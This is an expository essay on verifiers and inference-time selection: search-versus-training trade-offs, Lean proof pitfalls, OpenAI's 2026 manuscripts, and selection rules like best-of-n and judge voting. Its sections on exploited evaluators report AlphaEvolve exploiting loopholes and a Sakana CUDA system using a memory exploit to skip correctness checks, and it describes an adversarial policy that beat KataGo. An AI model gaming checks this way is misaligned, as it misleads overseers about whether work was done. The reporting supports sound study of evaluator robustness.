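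*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An agent trained with ten times as much compute needed about 15 times less compute during play to reach the same strength. A better-trained network needs less search because it proposes better moves and judges positions more accurately. Similarly, AlphaProof's final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search steps, while earlier versions solved fewer even with vastly more search.

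Such measurements use opponents that play ordinary strong moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that are normally superhuman. The opponent, which did not play Go especially well, led KataGo to form a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until it was too late to prevent their capture. Giving KataGo far more search made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

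The error was in KataGo's value network. The rules recorded each loss correctly, but KataGo had to commit to each move before they could correct the network. A theorem prover is in a better position because it can withhold its answer until the exact check succeeds. If AlphaProof's network misjudges a partial proof, the search may waste days or miss the proof entirely, but it cannot submit a false proof that the kernel has rejected.

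### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel cannot detect that a formal statement differs from the intended one. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who uses natural numbers where integers were intended can easily prove that a − b is never negative, although this is false for integers. The same mistake can make a true theorem unprovable. The rule (a − b) + b = a holds for integers but fails for natural numbers, where (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3.

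This kind of error affects every candidate for a problem at once, so drawing more proofs does not average it out. It also accounts for a larger share of accepted proofs when the problems are harder. Suppose 10 of 1,000 formal statements are accidentally trivial, and a prover proves all ten. If it also proves half of the other 990, about 2% of its accepted proofs do not prove the intended statement. If it proves only 2% of the other 990, the share is about a third.

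Benchmark designers therefore have to check the statements carefully. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a set of 68 problems. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of them in Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI system formalise the other 18. The statements are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that some may still contain errors.

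Translation errors matter less in training. Hubert and colleagues point out that a badly translated statement is still a valid formal problem, so AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving it. For their benchmarks, they used statements formalised by hand.

### Missing proofs and extra assumptions

Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets an author leave part of a proof unfinished, so a system that treats any file that compiles as a proof could accept one with the hardest step missing. An author can also add axioms, and a single false axiom, such as 0 = 1, allows a proof of any statement. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, so these gaps are easy to check for. The tactic native_decide runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result, so a compiler bug could also let a false theorem through.

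The software around the kernel needs similar care. AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic whose result contains "sorry". But to test one step separately, the environment temporarily closes the remaining goals with a private placeholder axiom. If the network could use this axiom in its own proofs, it could prove anything, so Hubert and colleagues limited the axiom's visibility, and the kernel checks the finished proof.

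### Evaluators that search learns to exploit

Many discovery systems rely on a program that measures candidates numerically, which can accept invalid candidates even if it looks as strict as a proof checker. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at every one of those points but −1 halfway between them. Random candidates would rarely have this flaw, but a search that keeps and modifies whatever scores best can find it and build on it. A false positive rate measured on random candidates is therefore a poor guide to whether the candidates the search eventually submits are valid.

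AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, also uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and an evaluator to score each version. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems and reported that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points instead of over a continuous range.

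Sakana AI had a similar problem in 2025 with a system that wrote faster CUDA programs, which run on graphics chips. The company first announced very large speed-ups. After outside users tested the programs, it said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. Even a precise measurement of such a program's speed doesn't show whether it did the work.

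### What Lean settles about OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems in the evaluation.

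Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. The share was higher in an earlier, much smaller release. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each of the ten results OpenAI published in August came with a machine-checkable formal proof.

If a formal statement in the October release matches the claimed theorem and its proof uses no extra assumptions, the theorem is true, however badly the manuscript explains it and however many attempts failed before the proof was found. But when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this usually takes much less work than checking a long proof, though it requires someone who understands both the subject and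 Lean.

A Lean proof also does not show that the written proof beside it is sound. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

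They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The company announced in September that a solution to these equations can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time. One estimate in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate and the argument for it both differ between the written proof and the Lean version.

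Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The main theorem can therefore be proven even if individual lemmas in the paper are not, so a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate still has to check it by hand.

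Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, because ordinary language is ambiguous, translating mathematical text faithfully is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result is about handling every possible text, so it does not prevent a specialist from confirming that a particular theorem and its formal statement agree.

More than half of the main results in the October release have no Lean proof and need the same scrutiny as any other unreviewed mathematics. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims among other changes, according to Infobae's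 *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because readers had examined only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

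The number of failed attempts does matter for the results without a Lean proof. Suppose a model writes one proof for each of 4,000 problems and 300 of the proofs are correct. A check that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 2% of wrong ones would pass 285 correct proofs and 74 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the published results would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's checks may be much better or worse. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how strongly it selected the results.

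## Which methods stop the decline, and which raise the ceiling?

Most tasks have no sound verifier, so a designer must either use a selection rule that is less sensitive to scoring errors or make the scores more accurate. In the earlier example with low, middle and high scores, best-of-n accuracy peaks at 61% with eight draws and then falls towards 25%. A less sensitive selection rule can prevent the fall, but wrong answers would still outnumber correct ones three to one among the highest scores, and only a better verifier can change that ratio.

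### Inference-Time Pessimism

Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was before selection, so a rare answer with an undeservedly high score does more harm as N grows. Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule, Inference-Time Pessimism, that limits this factor whatever the value of N. For scores between 0 and 1, the rule multiplies the generator's probability of each answer by a weight:

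w = max(0, (score − b)/β).

The designer chooses β, and the baseline b is set so that the weights average 1 over the generator's answers. An answer that scores below b is never selected, and no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β. In the earlier case, where one answer in 10,000 is worthless but outscores all the rest, that answer makes up at most 0.11% of submissions when β = 0.1, compared with 63% under best-of-10,000.

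The algorithm approximates these weights in four steps:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the baseline b that makes the average weight of these N answers equal to 1.
3. Draw N more answers and go through them one at a time, accepting each with probability w/M. Here M = (1 − b)/β, the weight of an answer with a perfect score.
4. Submit the first accepted answer. If there is none, submit one further random draw.

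Suppose the low, middle and high scores in the example are 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.15, the baseline is about 0.02 and the three weights are 0, 3.2 and 6.5. The middle group then supplies 74% of the submitted answers and the high group 26%, so 68% of submissions are correct. Other values of β give these results when N is large:

| β | Accuracy | Average draws in step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.7 |
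| 0.2 | 59% | 5.2 |
| 0.15 | 68% | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 54% | 12 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 25 |

Once N is large enough, accuracy stays at the level in the table as N increases further. That level depends heavily on β, and a very small β fails in the same way as best-of-n. The best accuracy in the table is higher than the 61% peak of best-of-n, but rejection sampling that accepts samples with middle and high scores does better still, at 74%.

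The guarantee uses the same quantities as the bound for plain best-of-N: the coverage coefficient C and the reward model's error ε. If N is larger than 1/β by a logarithmic factor, the shortfall from the ideal is at most about

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

leaving out constants. The middle term is the cost of holding back too much, and the last is the cost of trusting the scores too much. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.003 and the sum is 0.09, half the minimum of 0.19 for best-of-N. But the tighter bound for best-of-N, which applies when the ideal is simply to give correct answers, is about 0.08 with 50 candidates. Pessimism therefore has no clear advantage over a well-chosen N on tasks where answers are either right or wrong.

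Huang and colleagues note that accuracy can still decline under this guarantee, because it can start above the guaranteed level and then fall towards it. The best β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so the designer has to test several values of β on problems with known answers.

One experiment on GSM8K used the OpenAssistant reward model to choose among answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer, while pessimism with its best β was 0.9% more accurate, a gain within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models in the study, both methods improved accuracy by 12–13%, with best-of-8,192 slightly ahead.

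This comparison favours pessimism, because it uses the best β but does not look for the best N. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) observe in *From Curiosity to Caution* that, for most generators and reward models, pessimism struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. A smaller N would usually have done about as well as pessimism with far less computation. Pessimism's main benefit is that choosing too large an N does little harm.

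### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best setting for a selection rule from a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores. It converts the reward-model scores to percentiles and estimates r(u), the average true reward at percentile u. For best-of-n, it then solves

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

The left side is the slope of the average true reward as n increases, so it is zero at a peak. Suppose r(u) = u − 0.5u^10, so true reward first rises with score and then falls. The average true reward of best-of-n is then n/(n+1) − 0.5n/(n+10). This peaks at n = 6.3, which HedgeTune rounds to 6.

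For best-of-n, HedgeTune therefore chooses a smaller n. It assumes that the curve of average true reward against n has only one turning point, so in the earlier counterexample with two, it could return the n at the bottom of the dip instead of at a peak. A designer can check for this by using the same data to compute the average true reward for every n before relying on the result.

Best-of-Poisson, from the same paper, runs best-of-n with a random number of candidates, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and increased by one, so it uses μ + 1 candidates on average. It is designed to get the highest possible reward-model score for a given KL divergence from the generator, and it needs at most 0.007 more KL than the best possible method for the same average score. But high scores from a faulty reward model are what cause the decline, and in the experiments the true reward under Best-of-Poisson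 also rose and then fell. μ therefore needs the same tuning as n in best-of-n, although it can take any positive value, not just whole numbers.

Khalaf and colleagues also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. When the reward model was misleading only among its top 5% of answers, this milder rule with the best λ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. With trained reward models, tuning λ let it reach peak true reward and stay there as n grew.

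Exponential weights offer less protection than the linear ones in Inference-Time Pessimism. With λ = 10, exponential weights can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as before, while linear weights with the corresponding β of 0.1 can make it at most 11 times as likely. Huang and colleagues point out that, in some cases, no setting of the exponential weights achieves the guarantee of Inference-Time Pessimism.

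All this tuning requires true scores for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a model judge or a stronger, more expensive reward model could provide them. Tuning would then pick the setting that scores best under that model, which may itself overrate certain answers.

### Penalising unusual answers

Yu and colleagues' "caution" method lowers the scores of answers unlike those the generator usually gives. They train a small network on the generator's answers to the GSM8K training problems to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network becomes accurate on typical answers, so a large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward-model score and submits the answer with the highest adjusted score.

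Training this network doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, and using it takes about as much compute as running the reward model once more. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate up to 512 candidates and the OpenAssistant reward model to score them. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks, most of them outside mathematics.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
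|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward score with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution did better than choosing a smaller N. Even with 512 candidates, caution was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than plain best-of-n was at its peak. The paper describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with N, but its figures show a 1.5-point drop after the peak. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares caution at its peak with plain best-of-n at 512 candidates.

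The penalty alone did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets, although it ignores the reward score. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing typical answers, though some may come from formatting. In one example, the reward score ranked a wrong answer without the required format first among 1,000 candidates and a correct answer in the right format 976th. The penalty moved the wrong answer to 996th and the correct one to first.

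When the generator rarely solves a problem, though, a correct answer may be unusual, and the penalty could push it down the ranking. The method also can't help when a typical answer is wrong.

Caution still has settings to tune, but they don't need to be exact. With 512 GSM8K candidates, accuracy was 80–81% when the penalty made up 60–100% of the adjusted score, and 72.5% when it made up 20%. Networks that predicted the reward model's representations more accurately selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that such a network also predicts the representations of unusual answers well, so it doesn't flag them.

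### Getting a finer verdict from one judge

A selection rule can use only the information in the scores. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the generator allows, there is a case where the shortfall is at least ε√C/4. Guaranteeing a smaller shortfall requires more accurate scores or a generator that produces good answers more often.

One way to get better scores is to use more computation for judging. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* without training a new judge. They give a language model two attempts at a task and ask it to rate each on a 20-level scale. An ordinary model judge would return the most likely rating, but their method averages all the ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4.

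In one database task, a correct attempt and a faulty one looked almost equally good. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge with a five-level scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would have given about 56 correct rankings. Averaging over the same five levels removed the ties and gave 69 correct rankings and 31 wrong ones. Using 20 levels raised the number of correct rankings to 77.

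The method also repeats each evaluation and averages the results. For programming tasks, it checks separately whether the attempt meets the specification, produces the right output and is free of errors. The researchers measured how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

| Change | Before | After |
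|---|---|---|
| From 1 scoring level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From a single criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

One evaluation with the finer score was about as accurate as 16 evaluations by an ordinary judge, where much of the repetition only broke ties.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of candidates, so Kwok and colleagues use a shorter tournament instead of comparing every pair. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbours, placing it first in one comparison and second in the other to cancel any bias toward one position. They then compare every candidate with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

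On Terminal-Bench V2, selection from five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect choice would have given 92.1%. On SWE-benchVerified, the researchers took one attempt from each of three models. Selection raised the success rate from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect choice would have given 84.4%. Selection therefore captured 38% of the available gain on Terminal-Bench V2 and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat the strongest of the three models (76.8%) by only 1.4 points.

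These tests used at most five candidates per task, so they show that better judging helps with small batches, but they don't show how high the ceiling is. Kwok and colleagues point out that repeating an evaluation removes random variation in the judge's scores but not any consistent bias.

### Combining different verifiers

Different verifiers may have different biases, so combining them could remove errors that remain when one verifier is run repeatedly. Weaver, which merges many weak verifiers into one score, does not do this reliably. In Iyengar's tests, choosing the answer Weaver scored highest beat selection with model judges on MATH-500 but did worse than a single judge call per candidate on GPQA.

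The single-call method picks at random among accepted candidates, so the poor result on GPQA may come from the highest combined scores being unreliable, even if the scores are reasonable overall. A designer who had tested Weaver only on MATH-500 would have chosen the wrong method for GPQA.

### When more judges lower the ceiling

A simpler way to combine judges is to take a majority vote on each candidate, which makes the likelier verdict even more likely. With nine independent calls, a wrong answer that has a 25% chance of passing a single judge has a 5% chance of passing the vote, but one that has a 75% chance of passing a single judge has a 95% chance.

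The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of the true positive rate T to the false positive rate F. Iyengar proves that a majority of k calls lowers the ceiling compared with a single call exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than true ones.

In his example, 40% of a generator's answers are correct. Among the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of passing each judge call and the rest have a 5% chance, so F, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 47% with one call and approaches 60% with many. If judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the other 10%, then T, the share of correct answers accepted, stays at 90%, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50% as calls are added. If every correct answer instead has a 60% chance of passing each call, T rises from 60% towards 100% and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. More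 judges can therefore raise the ceiling even when they accept more wrong answers.

He measured both rates with answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sending each call to one of eight model judges at random.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances multiplied by | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| True acceptances multiplied by | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Share of problems where the ceiling fell or rose | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
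| Average ceiling | About 72% both times | From 57% to 64% |
| Verified success, 4 candidates | No gain | +1.2 points |
| Verified success, 16 candidates | No gain | +3.3 points |
| Verified success, 64 candidates | No gain | +4.8 points |

With a majority vote, verified success on MATH-500 changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and the vote accepts nearly all of those. On GPQA, the vote removed a quarter of the false acceptances.

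A forecast based on the judges' average error rates on GPQA predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 candidates, twice the actual gain. These rates vary with the difficulty of the question, and an average over all questions doesn't show this variation.

### What independent errors would buy

Voting among judges would be very effective if their errors were independent. Suppose 1% of a generator's answers are correct, and each judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The table gives the precision ceiling when all errors are independent, and when 1% of wrong answers pass every judge but errors are otherwise independent.

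| Judges voting | All errors independent | 1% of wrong answers pass every judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 58% | 40% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 50% |

A single judge gives the same ceiling whether or not it shares errors with other judges, so testing judges one at a time cannot reveal shared errors. With the shared errors, adding judges beyond nine brings almost no improvement, because wrong answers that pass every judge are about as common as correct answers.

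The measurements are much closer to the case with shared errors. On MATH-500, a single call to a randomly chosen judge accepts 51% of wrong answers. If the eight judges made independent errors at that rate, at least six of them would accept a wrong answer about 15% of the time, but they actually do so a third of the time.

Repeated calls to one judge are even less independent. Fifteen independent verdicts, each right 75% of the time, would produce a correct majority 98% of the time. But when Kwok and colleagues averaged 16 evaluations from a judge with about that accuracy, the average ranked the two attempts correctly only 77.5% of the time. Combining verdicts on three different criteria raised accuracy to 78.3%, compared with the roughly 85% expected if those verdicts had been independent.

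Different generators also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much a second model can add to coverage. Iyengar found this on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have raised coverage by about 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6.

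## How can the right number of samples be found in advance?

A developer usually has a generator, a verifier, a fixed budget and a limited set of tasks with known answers. Before choosing the number of samples, the developer has to estimate how often the generator is right and how often the verifier is wrong.

### Why the verifier cannot grade its own selections

The easiest test is to try several numbers of samples and plot how often the verifier accepts at least one candidate. This needs no labels, but it counts every false positive as a success. On the earlier task, where 10% of candidates are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of correct and 5% of wrong ones, ten draws produce an accepted answer 77% of the time but a correct submission only 51% of the time. If the verifier instead accepts 10% of wrong candidates, accepted answers rise to 86% and correct submissions fall to 43%, so a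 developer who compared the two verifiers by this test would pick the worse one.

Scores have the same problem, because the winner's average score can't fall as the batch grows, even if its quality does. The labels therefore have to come from a stricter source than the verifier, such as reference answers, a larger test suite or expert graders.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, starts with a pilot in which the developer draws 8 to 64 candidates per task and records whether each is correct and how the verifier rated it. In his CodeContests tests, the pilot used 32 programs for each of 70 problems, or 2,240 labelled programs per generator.

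A task with no correct candidate among 32 may be impossible or just hard, so the planner combines each task's results with the distribution of solve rates across all tasks. Suppose solve rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.9, which has a mean of 25% and puts many tasks near zero. A task with no successes in 32 tries then has an estimated solve rate of 0.9% and a 65% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 tries. Using the observed rate of zero as the estimate would predict no success in any number of tries.

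The planner also estimates how strongly failures are correlated. For each pair of generators, it fits one correlation between their solve rates. For repeated judge calls, it uses the share of judges that accepted each pilot candidate, so it does not count a second call as fully independent evidence.

It then predicts verified success for every configuration the budget allows and picks the one with the highest prediction. If one judge call uses as much of the budget as generating one candidate, a budget of 64 allows 32 candidates with one call each, or six candidates with nine calls each.

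Iyengar tested the choices on tasks outside the pilot. The table shows regret, the number of percentage points by which a choice fell short of the best configuration in hindsight.

| Setting | Planner | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.5 | Strongest model: 12.4; most accurate model for its cost: 19.8 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.6 | Strongest model: 0.9; most accurate model for its cost: 3.7 |
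| MATH-500, model judges | 0.1 | One call per candidate: 0.1; nine calls: 1.7 |
| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | One call per candidate: 2.6; nine calls: 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, model verifier | 0.3 | Threshold of 0.5: 2.6; no verifier: 3.6 |

In several rows, a fixed rule does nearly as well as the planner, but the rule differs from row to row. The largest gap, on MATH, is partly due to an unrealistic rule. At the smallest budgets, using the strongest model would exceed the budget, so the rule submits nothing, while the planner draws three answers from a smaller model and solves 36% of problems. A developer would presumably switch to the smaller model too.

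On SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt had lowered the resolve rate, the planner used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. But its regret of 0.3 depended on letting the verifier's error rates vary between issues. With pooled error rates, regret was 2.4, hardly better than with the fixed threshold. When Iyengar had the planner choose automatically between varying and pooled rates, regret was 0.6.

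Inaccurate predictions can still lead to good choices. If every prediction is ten points too high, the same configuration still ranks first. On MATH, the largest prediction error among the configurations averaged 11 points, but regret averaged only half a point. Assuming that errors are independent is more harmful because it favours some configurations over others, and it raised regret by a factor of 1.2 to 4.8.

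### Forecasting beyond the pilot

The planner's formula can also forecast success at budgets far larger than the pilot's. Iyengar compared its forecasts with those of a power law fitted to the pilot's results. The table gives the average errors in percentage points and the CodeContests result with real tests, where the planner had a small lead.

| Forecast | Largest budget | Planner | Power law |
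|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Verified success, SWE-bench with fixed thresholds | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Verified success, HumanEval tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Verified success, SWE-bench with the highest score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The power law did badly in the first row because it kept predicting growth after verified success had levelled off. That row is the easiest test for the planner, since the simulated verifier makes the kind of errors the formula assumes. The planner did worse than the power law on coverage, which has no precision ceiling, and on top-score selection, where its forecast depends on rare extreme scores. The two methods were statistically tied on coverage by a pool of 175 different SWE-bench systems.

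An accurate forecast of coverage can still be a poor guide to verified success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) improves coverage forecasts by fitting a beta distribution of solve rates and dividing the pilot's samples unevenly among questions. But when Iyengar predicted verified success with real verifiers using a power law fitted to coverage, the predictions were off by 6 to 24 points.

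### Certifying a measured curve

Even if a developer measures the whole curve, the highest of 64 measured points may be highest by luck. A separate 95% interval around each point does not account for choosing among the points afterwards, so Sarkar and Baichoo construct a band that contains the entire true curve with 95% probability. When it does, the budget with the highest lower limit is close to the best one. With a margin of 1/32 (about three percentage points) on each side, it is at most about six points worse.

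A standard design for such a band needs 192,000 generated answers for 100 questions and budgets up to 64. Many of those answers are needed to account for differences between questions, which don't matter when the list of questions is fixed. Sarkar and Baichoo instead sample answers to every question in each round and compare two fresh batches per question. If the model nearly always gets a question right or nearly always gets it wrong, the two batches agree and the question adds little uncertainty. Batches also get smaller once the band is narrow enough at the larger budgets.

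Only a few answers in a batch need labels, because best-of-n changes its choice only when a new answer scores higher than all earlier ones. If there are no ties, this happens at the k-th answer with probability 1/k, so a batch of 64 needs fewer than five labels on average.

A test of the method used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with answers from the model gpt-6-luna. The verifier score was the model's own average log-probability for the answer. Certifying the best-of-n curve took 79,133 answers, 6,160 labels and $1.91 in generation costs. A program graded the answers and could reuse its result for repeated answers, so it made only 256 distinct checks.

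From one answer to 64, coverage rose from 73.6% to 96.0%, while best-of-n accuracy rose only to 76.7% and majority voting reached 78.7%. Best-of-n captured about 14% of the available gain. The bands show with at least 90% confidence that coverage at 64 exceeds best-of-64 accuracy by more than 12 points. However, they are too wide to reliably confirm a three-point gain, so a developer might still not know whether drawing 64 answers beats drawing one.

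Whether the method saves answers depends on the required precision. On 185 stored sets of scored answers, it typically needed 26% fewer answers than the alternative that needed the fewest for a margin of 1/32, but 40% more for a margin of 1/16.

The guarantee covers only the listed questions, but developers usually care about future ones. Sarkar and Baichoo give a simple correction for when the listed questions are a random sample from a larger population. With 100 questions, it widens the band by about 20 points on each side and adds a further 5% chance of error. Reducing the extra width to three points per side would take about 4,000 questions. Having few labelled questions can therefore be a greater obstacle than having few samples per question.

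The number of samples that works best on average can also be bad for individual tasks. In *The geometry of AI validation*, Fitas (2026) reanalysed GSM8K solutions from an 8B Llama model, scoring each answer by how often it appeared in a separate set of samples. Going from one solution to 4,096 raised average accuracy from 76.8% to 88.2%, but accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on 14 of the 127 problems, including one where it fell by 48 points.

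### Stopping early and moving the savings

A system that checks candidates as they arrive can stop at the first one the verifier accepts. Stopping there does not lower accuracy if the verifier only accepts or rejects. The system can then use the samples it saves on tasks that have no accepted answer.

Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, using measured solve rates and the error rates of the public tests.

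| Budget per task | Success, fixed plan | Success, stopping early | Budget spent when stopping early | Success, savings moved to unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 95% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 93% | 7.2% |
| 64 | 11.0% | 10.9% | 85% | 11.7% |
| 256 | 15.3% | 15.2% | 75% | 16.0% |

The gains are small because none of the generators ever solves most of these problems. Switching generators after each rejection helped at a budget of 16, but made no significant difference on average.

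The public tests rarely accept wrong programs, which makes it safer to keep trying the unsolved tasks. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) separates the outcomes into a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer. With the earlier verifier and a task where 1% of candidates are correct, raising the limit from 10 draws to 30 increases correct submissions from 7% to 13% and wrong ones from 38% to 71%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Iyengar's method for moving the budget does not account for the risk that a false acceptance ends work on a task.

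A system that selects answers by score may miss a higher-scoring one if it stops early. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) decides when to stop by weighing the value of a better answer against the resources another draw would use. If a developer can't put numbers on these, a variant stops at a chosen quality level, such as 0.9 for an answer nearly as good as a benchmark one. With a majority vote, a system can stop once further votes are unlikely to change the winner. *MARS* (2026) reports that such a rule saves about 41% of tokens on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

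Some systems have to assign attempts in advance because they cannot check answers along the way. A common rule gives harder tasks more attempts, but Bae shows that this can waste most of the budget. If a task already has k attempts, one more raises its coverage by

p(1 − p)^k,

which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts, a tenth adds 3.9 percentage points if p = 0.1, but only 0.9 points if p = 0.01 and 0.1 points if p = 0.5. The best allocation therefore favours tasks of intermediate difficulty and may give hopeless ones nothing. On sets of tasks that the model mostly failed, the best published rule of the "harder gets more" kind captured at most 13% of the possible gain over equal allocation, even when it used the true solve rates.

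Moving attempts between tasks also requires fairly good estimates of which tasks are solvable. In Bae's tests with a verifier, it beat taking unsolved tasks in turn only when the rank correlation between estimated and true solve rates was above about 0.3 to 0.55, depending on the method. Estimates from a related model's past results on the same tasks were accurate enough. For new tasks, low-compute estimates from the wording or from smaller models gained at most 1.7 points on the hardest sets with 16 attempts per task.

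### What a pilot cannot reveal

A verifier's error rates depend on the generator, so the developer has to repeat the pilot after upgrading the generator. The developer can reuse reference answers and test suites but has to replace any labels that people gave to individual candidates. Solve rates also change after an upgrade. When Iyengar forecast coverage from a small pilot of the oldest systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, every method greatly underestimated the coverage of later systems.

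Results at small sample budgets also cannot determine accuracy at large ones. Fitas took the average best-of-n accuracy on a set of programming tasks at each n from 1 to 8, then constructed score patterns that matched all eight averages. Across these patterns, best-of-100 accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 99.2%, while the measured accuracy was 71.5%.

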